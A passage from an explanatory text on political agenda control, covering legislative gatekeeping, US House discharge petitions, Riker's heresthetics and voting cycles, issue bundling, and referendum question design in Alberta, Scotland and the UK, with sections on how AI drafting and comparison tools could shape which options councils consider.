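A low roll rate could also arise because leaders persuade their members to vote together, or because the members already agree. *Party Power or Preferences?* (Cox, Kousser and McCubbins 2010) tried to separate these explanations by comparing votes with and without agenda control in two states, while the membership stayed much the same. In 1988 Colorado voters approved an amendment that guaranteed every bill a committee hearing and a vote. In California, costly bills go to a "Suspense File", where leaders can block them without a public vote on each, while cheaper bills do not.

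When the majority party controlled the agenda, it was rolled less often and the minority party was rolled more often. Notes on the student site Wikisum about a related paper by the same researchers report that, without agenda control, Colorado's Republican majority let through far more bills that moved policy to the left, and California's Democratic majority let through far more that moved it to the right.

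However, the effect on rolls was small. Wikisum's *Cox, Kousser, and McCubbins* points out that the minority did badly even without agenda control and concludes that party leaders' persuasion must matter more than their formal powers. That doesn't quite follow, because a party with more members would win more votes even if its leaders never pressured anyone. Evidence from other states is mixed. *A Direct Test of Legislative Gatekeeping* (Thieme, 2021) confirmed partisan gatekeeping in the Iowa House and the Wisconsin Assembly but could not distinguish it from non-partisan explanations elsewhere.

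### Does anyone really hold a gate?

Crombez, Groseclose and Krehbiel, in *Gatekeeping* (2006), question whether legislatures would want to give anyone the power to keep proposals from reaching a vote. They compare it with an ordinary veto, which lets the same person restore the status quo after members pass a bill, and find that the veto works better.

The five-voter line shows why. If the status quo is 85 and the chair has a veto instead of a gate, members can pass a bill for 56. The chair accepts it because 56 is 14 away from the chair's position, while 85 is 15 away. The chair and four of the five voters are better off than if the chair had blocked the bill at the start. Crombez and colleagues also looked for written rules that create a true gatekeeping right and found that they are rare, if they exist at all.

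This is a good objection to models that treat a committee's power to block proposals as absolute. It is weaker against the claim that gatekeeping happens, since a majority may have the right to override a committee but decide that doing so is not worthwhile.

The European Commission comes closer to having a formal power to keep proposals from a vote. Under the Treaty on European Union, the EU can generally adopt a law only if the Commission has proposed it. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, can ask for a proposal, but the Commission may decline if it gives reasons. A million citizens can also ask for one. More than 1.7 million people signed the "One of Us" initiative, which sought to end EU funding for activities that destroy human embryos. In 2014 the Commission declined to propose a law, and the EU's courts upheld its decision.

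The Commission also has some protection from amendments, because the Council generally needs unanimity to change a proposal against the Commission's wishes. But the Commission needs the Council and usually the Parliament to pass anything it wants, which gives it a reason to listen to their requests. Its power to refuse those requests is strongest when it is content with existing law.

### Getting round the gate

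In the US House, the main way to move a bill that a committee is blocking is the *discharge petition*. The Congressional Research Service's *Discharge Procedure in the House* (2026) explains the steps. A bill must first spend 30 legislative days in committee. Members can then sign a petition to release it. If 218 members sign, which is a majority of the 435 seats, the petition goes on a calendar. After seven more legislative days, any signer can announce a motion to discharge, and the Speaker must schedule it within two legislative days. If the motion passes, members can take up the bill.

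Petitioners now usually target a *special rule*, a resolution that sets the terms for debating the bill. They write this rule themselves and decide which amendments it allows, so a successful petition gives them some of the setter's power as well as a vote.

The discharge process is difficult by design. Don Wolfensberger, writing in The Hill, cites a count of 563 petitions filed between 1931 and 2002, of which the House adopted 26. It considered another 42 by other means, so the formal successes understate what petitions achieved. In *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power* (1987), Shepsle and Weingast offered one explanation for why petitions were rarely used. Committee members often helped negotiate the final text with the Senate, which gave them another chance to change or stop a bill that the floor had forced out of committee.

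Discharge petitions have become much more successful, with at least nine reaching 218 signatures in the Congress that began in January 2025. The table draws on the Congressional Research Service, Exiled Policy's *The Discharge Petition Process Is a Way to Break the Legislative Logjam*, Washington Examiner's *How the once-rare 'discharge petition' is frustrating House GOP leadership* (2026) and other news reports.

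| Subject | Reached 218 | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proxy voting for members with newborn children | 2025 | The sponsor made a deal with the Speaker, and the House shelved the petition's rule |
| Federal employees' bargaining rights | 2025 | Passed the House |
| Release of the Epstein files | 2025 | Leaders brought up a separate bill, which became law |
| Health insurance tax credits | 2025 | Passed the House |
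| Protected status for Haitian migrants | 2026 | Passed the House |
| Aid to Ukraine and sanctions on Russia | 2026 | Passed the House |
| Faster negotiation of first union contracts | May 2026 | Passed the House in June |
| Benefits for combat-injured veterans | September 2026 | Passed the House in November |
| A second Epstein files bill | November 2026 | Passed the House on 1 December and went to the Senate |

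A bill that gets past one obstacle often faces another. By mid-June, the Washington Examiner reported, only the first Epstein bill had become law. The others still had to pass the Senate and then win the president's signature or survive his veto.

Narrower House majorities are probably the main reason for the surge. Exiled Policy gives the average majority from 2001 to 2020 as 237 members. Against a majority of that size, with every seat filled, the minority would have needed 20 majority members to sign. In November 2026, the 214 Democrats needed only four Republicans.

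Finding even four can be difficult, because leaders can punish those who sign. Signatures used to stay secret unless a petition succeeded, but since 1993 the House has published them immediately, according to Leader's Edge (2026). Virginia Foxx, who chairs the House Rules Committee, said no member of the majority should ever sign a discharge petition. ABC News' *Discharge petition on 2nd Epstein files bill secures 218 signatures* (2026) reports that all four Republicans who signed were leaving Congress, so they had less to fear.

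Yet the second Epstein bill then passed by 419 votes to 4, ABC News reported. Some of the 419 may have preferred that the bill never reach a vote, but supported it once a public vote was certain because they didn't want to be seen opposing it. Keeping a bill from a vote can therefore protect members from taking a position, as well as protecting a policy from change.

Leaders can also respond to a petition by offering an alternative. In May 2026 Democrats began a petition for a bill to let more combat-injured veterans collect both full military retirement pay and full disability benefits. Weeks later, according to Roll Call's *Veterans benefit bill gets 218 signatures on discharge petition* (2026), Republicans announced a rival bill that would pay for the change by cutting benefits for tinnitus and sleep apnoea. In November the House passed two bills on the subject. News From The States' *Veterans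 Day US House vote on contentious bill incenses vets* (2026) reports that many veterans opposed one of them as a threat to future compensation.

The House could also make petitions harder to use, and an override protects members only as long as the people it inconveniences cannot remove it. Axios' *Mike Johnson gets bypassed more than any past speaker* (2026) reports that Speaker Mike Johnson briefly suggested changing the rules, and that Majority Leader Steve Scalise wanted a higher threshold for many such motions.

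### Decisions that never arise

A discharge petition requires an existing bill, so it cannot help with an idea that nobody has introduced, perhaps because its supporters expected to fail or be punished for trying.

Keeping issues from reaching a decision is central to Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz's critique of research on power. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), they objected to studies that looked at who won the important decisions in a city and concluded that the winners held power. They argued that people also exercise power when they shape values and procedures so that only issues harmless to them come up for public discussion. One of their examples is a professor who privately resolves to attack a long-standing policy at a faculty meeting but then says nothing. He may fear looking disloyal or think that nobody would support him. Because he stays silent, a record of the meeting would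 show no dispute and no winner.

Critics replied that researchers cannot study events that did not happen, and that people may be silent because they are content. Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) helps with this problem by comparing two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago adopted pollution controls in 1949, but Gary, which one company dominated, waited until 1962. Crenson argued that the company's reputation for power had kept the issue off Gary's agenda, even though the company did little. The towns may have differed in other ways, so the comparison is not conclusive, but it gives a reason to think that Gary's residents were not silent because they were content.

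### Can a drafting tool act as a gate?

When a congressional committee does not act on a bill, the bill still has a number, a sponsor and a text. Members know where it is and can start a petition to release it. If an AI system never suggests a park for the railway site, the councillors have no stalled proposal to bring to a vote.

The evidence that remains depends on how the option was left out. If the model wrote a park proposal and software discarded it, the operator's logs may still contain it. If the model refused to write one, an official using a chatbot would see the refusal, but councillors who received only the final list would not. If the model never generated the idea of a park, even complete logs would contain no trace of it.

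On the other hand, a drafting tool has no formal power to block a proposal. If a councillor can write "turn the site into a park" on a sheet of paper and get a vote on it, it may not matter that the AI's list left out the park. The councillor could even use a different chatbot to help draft the proposal.

A councillor will propose an option the tool leaves out only if the gain is worth the effort. Suppose the tool never suggests a budget of 50, but any member may propose it. Members dislike the work of writing and defending a proposal as much as having spending move 8 further from their favourite level. If the current budget is 60, moving to 50 brings spending 10 closer to what the voters at 20, 35 and 50 want, so one of them will propose it. If the current budget is 55, they gain only 5 each, so none of them will. The tool's omission therefore protects any current budget between 42 and 58.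 If a tight deadline makes members dislike the work as much as a move of 25, the protected range grows to between 25 and 75.

The committee chair blocked change between 50 and 90 because the chair wanted 70. The tool's range depends only on how hard it is to work without the tool, so an omission can block change even if nobody intended it to. The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that members notice what is missing and don't each wait for someone else to write the proposal.

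An AI-generated list meant to help councillors can block other proposals if it arrives too close to the deadline for motions. If councillors receive the list on Monday evening and the deadline was Monday noon, they cannot use their right to propose alternatives for that vote. A Wednesday deadline gives them a chance, but perhaps not enough time to get legal advice or a cost estimate. The council may then reject a rival proposal as unfinished when the real difference is that work on the AI's list started earlier.

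Relying on the tool has a similar effect over a longer period. A council that dismisses its drafting staff because the AI is cheaper keeps its formal right to amend but loses people who could help members use it. Even a legislature that keeps its drafters may find them busy repairing AI-written bills, as lawyers in the US House have to do. And if officials forward only motions that the software has accepted, or refuse texts written outside it, the operator has gatekeeping power in the strict sense.

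Even a limited chance to offer alternatives could help. *Minority Party Influence in Competitive Partisan Legislatures* (Krehbiel and Wiseman, 2012) models a legislature in which the majority party's leader makes the only proposal. Letting the minority leader offer a single amendment moved policy significantly closer to the median. But the minority leader in the model already knows what to propose, and councillors who have come to depend on the tool for ideas may not.

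A council could count how many successful motions began outside the tool. A high count would suggest that members can still bypass the tool, but a count of zero would be ambiguous, since the tool may be offering what members want or members may have stopped looking for alternatives. Discharge petitions were similarly hard to interpret when they were rare. A better test, following the approach used in Colorado and California, would be to have staff draft the options without the tool for a random selection of decisions. The council could then compare these decisions with the rest, looking at both the proposals that reach a vote and the ones that pass.

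## Adding a new issue to change the majority

A gatekeeper wins by keeping a proposal away from a vote. Someone who lacks that power and expects to lose can try adding another issue that divides the majority. Suppose most councillors want flats on the railway site but disagree about parking. An opponent of the flats may be able to break up that majority by getting the council to decide both questions.

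William Riker called this kind of manoeuvre *heresthetics*, from a Greek word for choosing. *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making* (Riker, 1984) defines it as "the dynamic manipulation of the conditions of choice". The term also covers strategic voting and control over the order of votes, but Riker's best-known examples involve new issues.

Heresthetics differs from rhetoric, which is persuasion. With heresthetics, Riker (1991) wrote, "conviction is at best secondary or not involved at all." For example, a politician could use rhetoric to convince a councillor that flats are ugly, or use heresthetics to get the council to vote on flats and parking together, which can change the councillor's vote without changing what they think of flats. Politicians often need both, since people may have to hear why the new issue matters before they will vote on it. Bueno de Mesquita and Shepsle write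 in *William Harrison Riker* that Riker's last book studied the two together.

### Freeport, nerve gas and the presidency

Riker's 1986 book *The Art of Political Manipulation* opens with a debate at Freeport, Illinois, on 27 August 1858. Abraham Lincoln, a Republican, was trying to take the Senate seat of Stephen Douglas, a Democrat. The Supreme Court had ruled the year before that Congress could not ban slavery in the federal territories. Lincoln asked Douglas whether the people of a territory could lawfully exclude slavery before the territory became a state. Saying no would offend Illinois voters who thought settlers should decide for themselves, and saying yes would offend Southern Democrats, whose support Douglas would need to become president.

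Douglas said yes, arguing that slavery could not survive without local laws to protect it and that a territorial legislature could decline to pass them. He kept his Senate seat, but in 1860 Northern and Southern Democrats nominated separate candidates for president, and Lincoln won with about 40% of the popular vote. In Riker's account, Douglas gained in the short run, but Lincoln gained more by making him take a position on an issue that divided the Democrats.

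The question may have mattered less than this suggests. Douglas had said much the same before Freeport, and he had already angered Southern Democrats by opposing a pro-slavery constitution for Kansas. Lincoln's intentions are also uncertain. Mr. Lincoln and Freedom's *Freeport, August 27, 1858* reports that his friends objected to the questions, and that people later interpreted his reply to them as a prediction that he would lose in 1858 and win in 1860. It is also unclear whether the split decided the election. If all the votes against Lincoln had gone to one opponent, he would still have won 169 electoral votes, more than the 152 he needed. But a united Democratic Party might have attracted some of Lincoln's voters.

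In Riker's second example, from 1970, the US government planned to move nerve gas from the Japanese island of Okinawa, then under American control, to a depot in Oregon. Senator Warren Magnuson represented neighbouring Washington state, which the shipment would pass through. A Senate amendment would have blocked funding for the move, but senators from other states had little reason to support it, because the gas had to go somewhere and their own voters did not live near the route.

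The United States was negotiating the return of Okinawa to Japan, and the Senate had resolved that the president should not change the island's status without its consent. Magnuson told other senators that the shipment was part of a deal the president was making without them, and that the Senate's rights were at stake. A senator who did not care where the gas went might still care about the Senate's rights, and the amendment passed. Congress banned the shipment, and in 1971 the military took the weapons to Johnston Atoll in the Pacific instead. The outcome satisfied Magnuson and the people living near the route and the depot, and the vote let senators who worried about presidential power assert themselves.

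Riker's explanation is plausible, but a single vote cannot show how senators would have voted if Magnuson had talked only about safety. Chemical weapons were already unpopular, partly because thousands of sheep had died near an army testing ground in Utah in 1968.

Raising a new issue can also backfire. At the Constitutional Convention of 1787, where each state had one vote, delegates argued all summer about how to choose a president. In late July they voted 7–4 to have the national legislature choose the president, rather than special electors. On 24 August John Rutledge of South Carolina, who supported this method, proposed that the two houses vote together. The small states had recently won equal representation in the Senate, and a joint ballot would let the larger House outvote it. Rutledge's motion passed 7–4, but it made the choice of a president a dispute between large and small states.

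Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania, who wanted a president independent of the legislature, used the dispute to revive an alliance with the small states. When he proposed electors again, the vote was tied 4–4, with two states divided. A committee then devised the Electoral College, which the convention approved 9–2 with a few changes. Riker thought election by the legislature would probably have survived if Rutledge had kept quiet.

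### Fifty flats or thirty-five

A new issue can change a decision on an old one. Suppose three councillors must decide how many flats to build on the railway site. Councillor A wants 20, B wants 50 and C wants 80. The current plan is for 50, the median, so no other number can win a majority against it.

An opponent of the flats now raises the question of parking. A and C each want 40 spaces, while B wants none, which is also what the current plan provides. Assume that one parking space matters as much as one flat, and that each councillor prefers whichever plan is closer to their ideal. A's ideal differs from the current plan by 30 flats and 40 spaces, so the distance is √(30² + 40²) = 50. The other distances work the same way:

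| Plan | Distance from A (20 flats, 40 spaces) | Distance from B (50 flats, 0 spaces) | Distance from C (80 flats, 40 spaces) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 flats, 0 spaces | 50.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 |
| 50 flats, 20 spaces | 36.1 | 20.0 | 36.1 |
| 35 flats, 10 spaces | 33.5 | 18.0 | 54.1 |

The opponent first proposes adding 20 parking spaces, and A and C vote for this while B votes against. The opponent then proposes 35 flats and 10 spaces, which passes because A and B prefer it to the amended plan. The council has cut the number of flats from 50 to 35, although no councillor has changed their mind about how many flats they want. C voted for the first change but ends up worse off than at the start.

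B and C both prefer the original plan to the final one, so the three plans form a majority cycle. The opponent therefore has to stop the council from voting again on the original plan. The opponent also needs C not to expect the second proposal. If C did, C would vote against the first, and the original plan would survive.

The second proposal wins only because it combines two changes. Either change alone would have lost, since only A would have supported cutting the flats to 35 while keeping 20 parking spaces, and only B would have supported cutting the parking to 10 spaces while keeping 50 flats.

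### Several issues in one vote

Putting several issues into one vote is called *bundling*. It can produce a majority for a package even if every part of it would fail separately. Suppose five voters consider three measures, and each will support the package if they like at least two of them:

| Voter | New car park | Longer library hours | Street cameras | Vote on the package |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
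| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | No | No | No | No |
| 5 | No | No | No | No |
| Result | Fails 2–3 | Fails 2–3 | Fails 2–3 | Passes 3–2 |

This is the *Ostrogorski paradox*, named after Moisey Ostrogorski, a critic of political parties who objected that they make voters accept a whole programme at once. It can occur even when every voter understands what they are voting for. If voters judge each measure separately, majority preferences among the possible packages form a cycle. All three measures together beat no measures by 3–2, but 3–2 majorities would then drop the cameras, the library hours and the car park in turn, leaving no measures. A setter who knows which voters like which measures can easily search for such a package. An LLM that writes compromise proposals may also create one without anyone intending it, because adding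 something for each group is an obvious way to win support.

A package that passes this way may still be a good result. Voters 1, 2 and 3 may care a lot about the measures they like, while 4 and 5 may only slightly dislike all three. Separate votes can also go wrong when measures depend on one another. Suppose one voter wants a new library and a tax to pay for it, a second wants the library but would pay for it by cutting bus services, and a third wants neither the library nor the tax. In separate votes, the library passes 2–1 and the tax fails 2–1. The council then has a library and no way to pay for it unless it also cuts bus services, which only one of the three voters suggested.

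*Single-subject rules* are meant to prevent the worst bundles. California's constitution, for example, bars citizens' initiatives that cover more than one subject. Deciding what counts as one subject is difficult. "Transport" could cover a bus lane and an airport, and a judge who dislikes a measure may be quicker to find two subjects in it. A rule may also apply to only some setters. Florida limits constitutional amendments proposed by citizens to one subject, but not those proposed by a commission that meets every twenty years. In 2018 the commission combined a ban on offshore oil drilling with a ban on vaping in indoor workplaces. About 69% of voters approved the amendment, but we can't tell from that how many wanted each ban.

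A government can instead ask about each issue separately, as on Alberta's ten-question ballot, which the next section discusses. This prevents bundling, though the government still chooses which issues voters decide.

### Did Riker's cycles happen?

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), Riker argued from the theory of cycles and manipulation that we cannot treat the result of a vote as the will of the people. *Can Populism Be Defended?* (Dowding 2006) distinguishes two parts of this argument.

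The first part relies on a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951 about methods for turning individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. Arrow set some reasonable-looking conditions: a method should work for any set of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, and rank any two options based only on how voters rank those two. He proved that the only methods that meet these conditions make one person a dictator. Riker inferred that there is no uniquely correct way to combine preferences. He called results "arbitrary" because different methods can produce different winners from the same rankings. Dowding explains that Riker did not mean the results are random.

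The second part is that people can manipulate any ordinary voting method by controlling the agenda or voting strategically. Riker argued that we therefore cannot tell whether a result reflects what voters sincerely prefer, and he called results "meaningless" for that reason. He still supported elections because they let voters remove bad officials.

In *Democracy Defended* (2003), the political theorist Gerry Mackie replied that cycles and manipulation are not harmful or frequent enough to justify this scepticism. He went through the published examples one by one and argued that the evidence for each was weak or that the manipulation had not happened. Dowding disagrees with parts of Mackie's theory but considers these case studies the best part of the book.

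The 1860 election was one of Riker's main examples. Riker estimated how voters would have ranked all four candidates and found a cycle among the top three. In the chapter *Antebellum politics concluded*, Mackie finds that five voting methods, including head-to-head comparison and the Borda count, would all have chosen Douglas. Lincoln won because the system counted only first choices and then converted them into electoral votes. Voters marked only one candidate, so both Riker and Mackie had to estimate the rest of each voter's ranking. But if Mackie is right, Lincoln's win shows a problem with that voting system, not that voters lacked a coherent majority preference.

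Mackie also disputes Riker's account of how slavery became such a divisive issue. According to Mackie's summary in the chapter *Unmanipulating the manipulation*, Riker thought that northern members of the Whig Party, then the weaker party, wanted an issue that would split the Democrats. In Riker's account, their first attempt was the Wilmot Proviso of 1846, which would have banned slavery in land acquired from Mexico. However, Mackie points out in the chapter on the proviso that northern Democrats proposed it. Many people also opposed slavery for moral reasons and would have raised the issue whether or not it helped a party.

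Mackie also rejects the 1787 cycle in *More of Riker's cycles debunked*. Even in Riker's account, the evidence for it is thin. Legislative election beat electors, and legislative election by joint ballot beat legislative election without a joint ballot, but electors only tied with the joint ballot. The votes were also a month apart, and some delegates had gone home in between. Still, Rutledge's motion may have changed the outcome without creating a cycle, because it gave the small states a new reason to oppose election by the legislature.

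Mackie argues more generally that Riker could not consistently say both that manipulation is everywhere and that nobody can discover voters' preferences, because a setter can manipulate an agenda only by knowing roughly what voters want. This is a strong objection to the claim that results are meaningless. It is less reassuring about future setters, because an AI system that predicts preferences could give them the knowledge they need. Dowding reports that Mackie also considers professional politicians too shrewd to fall for such tricks, but most referendum voters have much less practice.

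The strength of Riker's argument depends on how often preferences produce cycles. Mackie, in *Is Democracy Impossible?*, argues that people's rankings are usually similar enough for reasonable voting methods to pick the same winner. The PrefLib rankings, in which cycles were uncommon, support this. Riker's general scepticism therefore looks too strong, but his warning applies to the council that approved 35 flats. Both votes were free and valid, yet two of the three councillors would rather have kept the original plan. A majority vote is better evidence of what people want if they could also have voted on the obvious alternatives, including the separate parts of a package.

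### The criteria in an AI-written comparison

An AI system that compares options needs criteria, such as cost, fairness or security. These criteria are issue dimensions, and whoever lists them decides which trade-offs voters see. If a table about the railway site covers only revenue and maintenance costs, the park will probably look worse than the supermarket in every column. Adding a column for access to green space shows what the council would give up by choosing the supermarket.

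If the system combines the columns into a total, the way it divides up the criteria can also decide which option comes first. Suppose it gives each option a score out of ten and takes the average:

| Option | Cost | Green space | Average | Average if cost becomes two columns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supermarket | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 6.7 |
| Park | 3 | 9 | 6.0 | 5.0 |

The last column splits cost into building costs and running costs, with the same scores for both. Neither option has changed, but the supermarket now wins because cost counts twice. A councillor who sees only the totals could not notice this.

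The operator may specify the criteria in its instructions, or the model may choose them if an official simply asks it to "compare these options". (A later section describes a study of which policy dimensions models pay attention to.) Councillors can ignore a listed criterion they consider unimportant. An omitted criterion is harder to deal with because they have to think of it themselves and then find out how each option performs on it.

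Listing more criteria is only a partial solution, because extra dimensions give a setter more opportunities to divide a majority. Riker wrote that when people can judge a decision by several standards, it is "almost certain" that no option has majority support over all others, though the PrefLib results suggest that this is too pessimistic. An operator with good predictions of voters' views could have software search for the issue most likely to divide a majority, as the opponent of the flats did with parking. The operator could do this without inventing anything false, by adding a true and relevant column about parking to the comparison and leaving out an equally relevant one that would hold the majority together.

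New issues also help people who would otherwise keep losing. *Losers in Politics (and How They Sometimes Become Winners)* (Shepsle, 2003) emphasises the role in Riker's work of out-of-power politicians who want to change their fortunes. Magnuson could argue in the Senate that the shipment raised a different issue. If an operator fixes the criteria in advance and the council debates only the resulting table, the operator can add issues and the losing side cannot. Councils could reduce this advantage by letting members add criteria before the system scores the options, and by voting separately on parts of a package that can work on their own.

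## Question wording and option sets in referendums

The Alberta government wrote the ten questions it put to voters on 19 October 2026 and decided which answers people could give. The province's Referendum Act lets the cabinet order a vote on any constitutional question or any other matter of public concern (Fluker, 2026, *2026 Referendum*).

Disputes over referendums often mix complaints about wording with complaints about options. One way to separate them is to imagine a voter who knows exactly what each answer would lead to. Better wording gives this voter no reason to change their vote, but a different set of options might. For example, calling a fee "reasonable" is a matter of wording, while asking whether to hold a later vote on leaving Canada, instead of whether to leave, changes the options.

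### Alberta's separation question

A separatist group in Alberta had collected signatures for a direct question. According to Elections Alberta's *Citizen Initiative Petition Verification Completed, Results Announced*, it asked whether the province should "cease to be a part of Canada" and become independent. A rival petition, with 404,293 verified signatures, asked whether Alberta should remain in Canada. Premier Danielle Smith's government used neither question. It gave voters a choice between remaining a province of Canada and having the government start the legal process for a later, binding referendum on separation.

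The extra stage may have had a legal purpose. In CBA National Magazine's *A ballot of word salads* (2026), law professor Gerard Kennedy describes it as a way to avoid triggering the government's duty to consult, after Indigenous groups argued that a binding referendum would affect their rights. But it also meant that supporters of independence could vote only to continue the process, alongside people who wanted to stay in Canada and thought a binding vote would settle the matter.

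Two polls compared the official question with a plain choice between staying and leaving. In May, the Angus Reid Institute's *Alberta Separation* (2026) found that 60% of 800 respondents would choose to remain under the official question and 35% would choose the process. On the plain question, 67% would stay and 30% would leave. In August, the Angus Reid Institute's *Alberta vote* (2026) found a smaller difference among 1,017 people, with remaining ahead by 61% to 33% on the official question and 65% to 30% on the plain one. The same people answered both questions, so some may have tried to keep their answers consistent. The polls also can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the options. Even on the plain question, 41% of those who would vote to leave said they mainly wanted to send a message to Ottawa.

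In the referendum, 74.95% voted to remain. A plain question would probably have produced an even larger majority for remaining, so there is strong evidence that the design did not hide a majority for independence.

The two options may also have differed in legal force. The cabinet declared the result non-binding, but Fluker argues that a vote to remain binds the government. The Referendum Act makes constitutional referendums binding, and remaining in Canada requires no further steps and violates no one's rights. He argues that a vote for the process would not have been binding, because starting it raised constitutional problems.

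### How the government did on the other nine

The government campaigned for a yes on all nine remaining questions, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Albertans divided on immigration questions after rejecting separation* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney urged Albertans to vote no. The table compares the official figures in Elections Alberta's *Referendum Results* (2026) with poll figures from Research Co.'s *Fewer Than 1/4 of Voters in Alberta Side with Separation* (2026). Research Co. polled 750 likely voters in late August, using the official wording. The poll figures leave out people who were not sure.

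| Question | Yes in the August poll | Yes in the referendum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. More provincial control over immigration, in order to reduce it | 71% | 54.9% |
| 2. Public services only for citizens, permanent residents and people with an Alberta-approved status | 64% | 52.5% |
| 3. A 12-month wait for social support for non-permanent residents | 70% | 53.1% |
| 4. Health and education fees for non-permanent residents | 68% | 51.8% |
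| 5. Proof of citizenship to vote | 73% | 58.1% |
| 6. Provinces choose the judges of their higher courts | 59% | 45.4% |
| 7. Abolish the federal Senate | 54% | 47.3% |
| 8. Opt out of some federal programmes and keep the funding | 51% | 42.4% |
| 9. Some provincial laws override conflicting federal laws | 58% | 44.2% |

Yes led on all nine questions in the August poll, though barely on Question 8. By October it had lost between 7 and 17 points, and the government lost all four constitutional questions. A sample that leaned towards the government probably doesn't explain the drop, because the same poll put support for remaining in Canada at 77% excluding the undecided, close to the actual 75%.

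Undecided voters account for much of the change on the four constitutional questions. Research Co. (2026) puts their share at 18% to 28% on those questions. On the question about judges, 45% of everyone polled said yes, and 45.4% of valid votes were yes, which is the result we would expect if nearly all the undecided had voted no. Undecided voters alone don't explain the change on immigration. On Question 1, 65% of everyone polled said yes, so even if all the undecided had voted no, yes should have done ten points better than it did. Some supporters must have changed their minds or stayed at home, unless the poll overstated their numbers.

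The government's wording did not guarantee it a win, even on questions where it started well ahead. We can't determine from the results how much the wording helped, because nobody gave a neutral version to a random half of the voters. Question 4 would have failed if neutral wording had reduced its support by 2 points, and Question 1 if the reduction had been 5 points. Question 5 would still have passed with 8 points less support. But many Albertans already favoured such restrictions. The Angus Reid Institute's *The other Alberta referendums* (2026) reported in April that 66% supported restricting temporary residents' access to government-funded social services.

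The five wins also had limited force. The cabinet had made those questions non-binding, and Kavanagh (2026) reports in *What will Alberta's 'clear mandate' on immigration look like now?* that critics called the immigration mandate slim. A yes on the constitutional questions would have been only a first step. BNN Bloomberg noted that, according to the Supreme Court of Canada, abolishing the Senate would need the consent of all ten provinces, the House of Commons and the Senate. The lawyer Robert Hawkes told CTV News Channel that the ballot had raised people's expectations, although the province could not make such changes alone.

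Choosing the subjects may have benefited the government whatever the results. Farrell (2026), in *Albertans split in early returns on remaining 9 referendum questions*, reports that critics saw the immigration questions as anti-immigrant "dog-whistling", while Smith said that immigration was a benefit but had to be economically sustainable. Opponents could campaign for a no, but the cabinet decided what the campaign was about. The cabinet was also working under new rules. CBA Alberta (2026), the provincial branch of the Canadian Bar Association, counts seven changes since December 2023 that affect, for example, who can put a question on the ballot and whether the government must act on the result.

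### What lawyers disliked about the questions

Question 9 is a single sentence of more than 50 words about which laws prevail in areas of "provincial or shared" authority. Karine Millaire, who teaches constitutional law in Montreal, told CBA National Magazine that the question would be hard even for dedicated law students. She also thought ten questions were too many for people to become well informed about.

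The bar association's volunteers found some of the immigration questions demanding. CBA Alberta (2026) noted that its draft explanations of Questions 2, 3 and 4 needed checking by specialists in fields including health, education, human rights and constitutional law.

Yet voters did not skip the hard questions. In the official totals, about 7.0% of the ballots on Question 9 were declined or rejected, compared with 6.3% on separation. Shauna Reilly and Sean Richey studied more than a thousand US state ballot questions in 2011 and found that people were more likely to leave a question blank if it was hard to read. In Alberta the difference was tiny, though the figures don't show how many people understood what they were voting for.

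Another complaint was that some words assumed part of the answer. Anyone who supports reducing immigration to "more sustainable levels" has accepted that present levels are unsustainable. Reith, in *Alberta's Referendum Has a Language Problem*, objects to this phrase and to "reasonable" fees, federal programmes that "intrude" and federal "interference". However, the questions with the strongest language about Ottawa did badly. Question 8, which contained "intrude" and promised that provinces would lose no money, got the lowest yes vote of the nine. Neutral wording might have lowered that vote further, or the language might have put people off.

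Millaire also criticised the grouping of topics. She thought the questions about immigration and federal power would encourage voters to think critically about Alberta's place in Canada when they reached the separation question. Any such effect was too small to prevent a three-to-one vote for remaining. Stephen Thiele, another lawyer, pointed out that Question 5 concerned voting rights but appeared among the immigration questions. It was the most successful of the nine, and the immigration label may have helped, but voters may also have supported it because showing a passport is simple.

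Neighbouring British Columbia held a much more one-sided vote in 2002. The government asked people whether they agreed with eight principles for treaty negotiations with Indigenous peoples, including that it should not expropriate private property for settlements. More than 80% of those who returned a ballot agreed with all eight, but only about 36% of voters returned one, after First Nations leaders called for a boycott. When opponents refuse to vote on the list at all, a large majority is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

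### Testing a question before the vote

The United Kingdom's Electoral Commission, which is independent of the government, assesses referendum questions. It interviews members of the public individually and in groups, asking what they think the question means and whether it seems to favour one side. It also consults campaigners and specialists in plain language and accessibility. The Commission can recommend changes but cannot impose them.

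For the 2014 independence referendum, the Scottish government proposed asking, "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" In the Electoral Commission's research, people said that "Do you agree" nudged them towards yes. The Commission recommended "Should Scotland be an independent country?" and the government accepted. The No side won with 55.3% of the vote.

The UK government first proposed the question "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?" for the 2016 referendum, with yes or no as the answers. The Electoral Commission was concerned that this mentioned only one outcome and let supporters of the status quo campaign for a yes. It recommended adding "or leave the European Union" and replacing yes and no with "remain" and "leave". Parliament agreed, and leave won with 51.9% of the vote.

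A gain of 2 points for remain would have reversed that result, so the change could have affected the outcome. The Commission's method cannot establish whether it did. Interviews are good for finding phrases that people misread or consider biased, but estimating a 2-point difference requires thousands of respondents, randomly assigned to different versions.

The Conservative peer Lord Ashcroft commissioned an experiment of this kind in Scotland in 2012, with three separate samples of about 1,000 people. Excluding the undecided, 41% answered yes to the Scottish government's wording. When "Do you agree" was changed to "Do you agree or disagree", the figure was 39%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A third version asked whether Scotland should become independent or remain part of the United Kingdom, and only 33% chose independence, 8 points below the first version. Chance alone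 would rarely produce a gap that large in samples of this size. Ashcroft opposed independence, but anyone could repeat the test. He did not test the wording that the Commission later recommended, so the experiment doesn't show how much the Commission's change affected the vote.

### Quebec and the Clarity Act

Canada's rules on clear questions came out of two referendums in Quebec. The 1980 question was 107 words long, and Policy Magazine's *To Leave or Not to Leave* calls it "especially convoluted". The question asked for a mandate to negotiate sovereignty together with an economic association with Canada, and promised another referendum before any change in political status. About 60% voted no.

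In 1995 the Quebec government asked voters whether the province should become sovereign once it had formally offered Canada a new economic and political partnership. The question also referred to a bill and to an agreement between party leaders, without explaining what they contained. The No side won by 50.6% to 49.4%.

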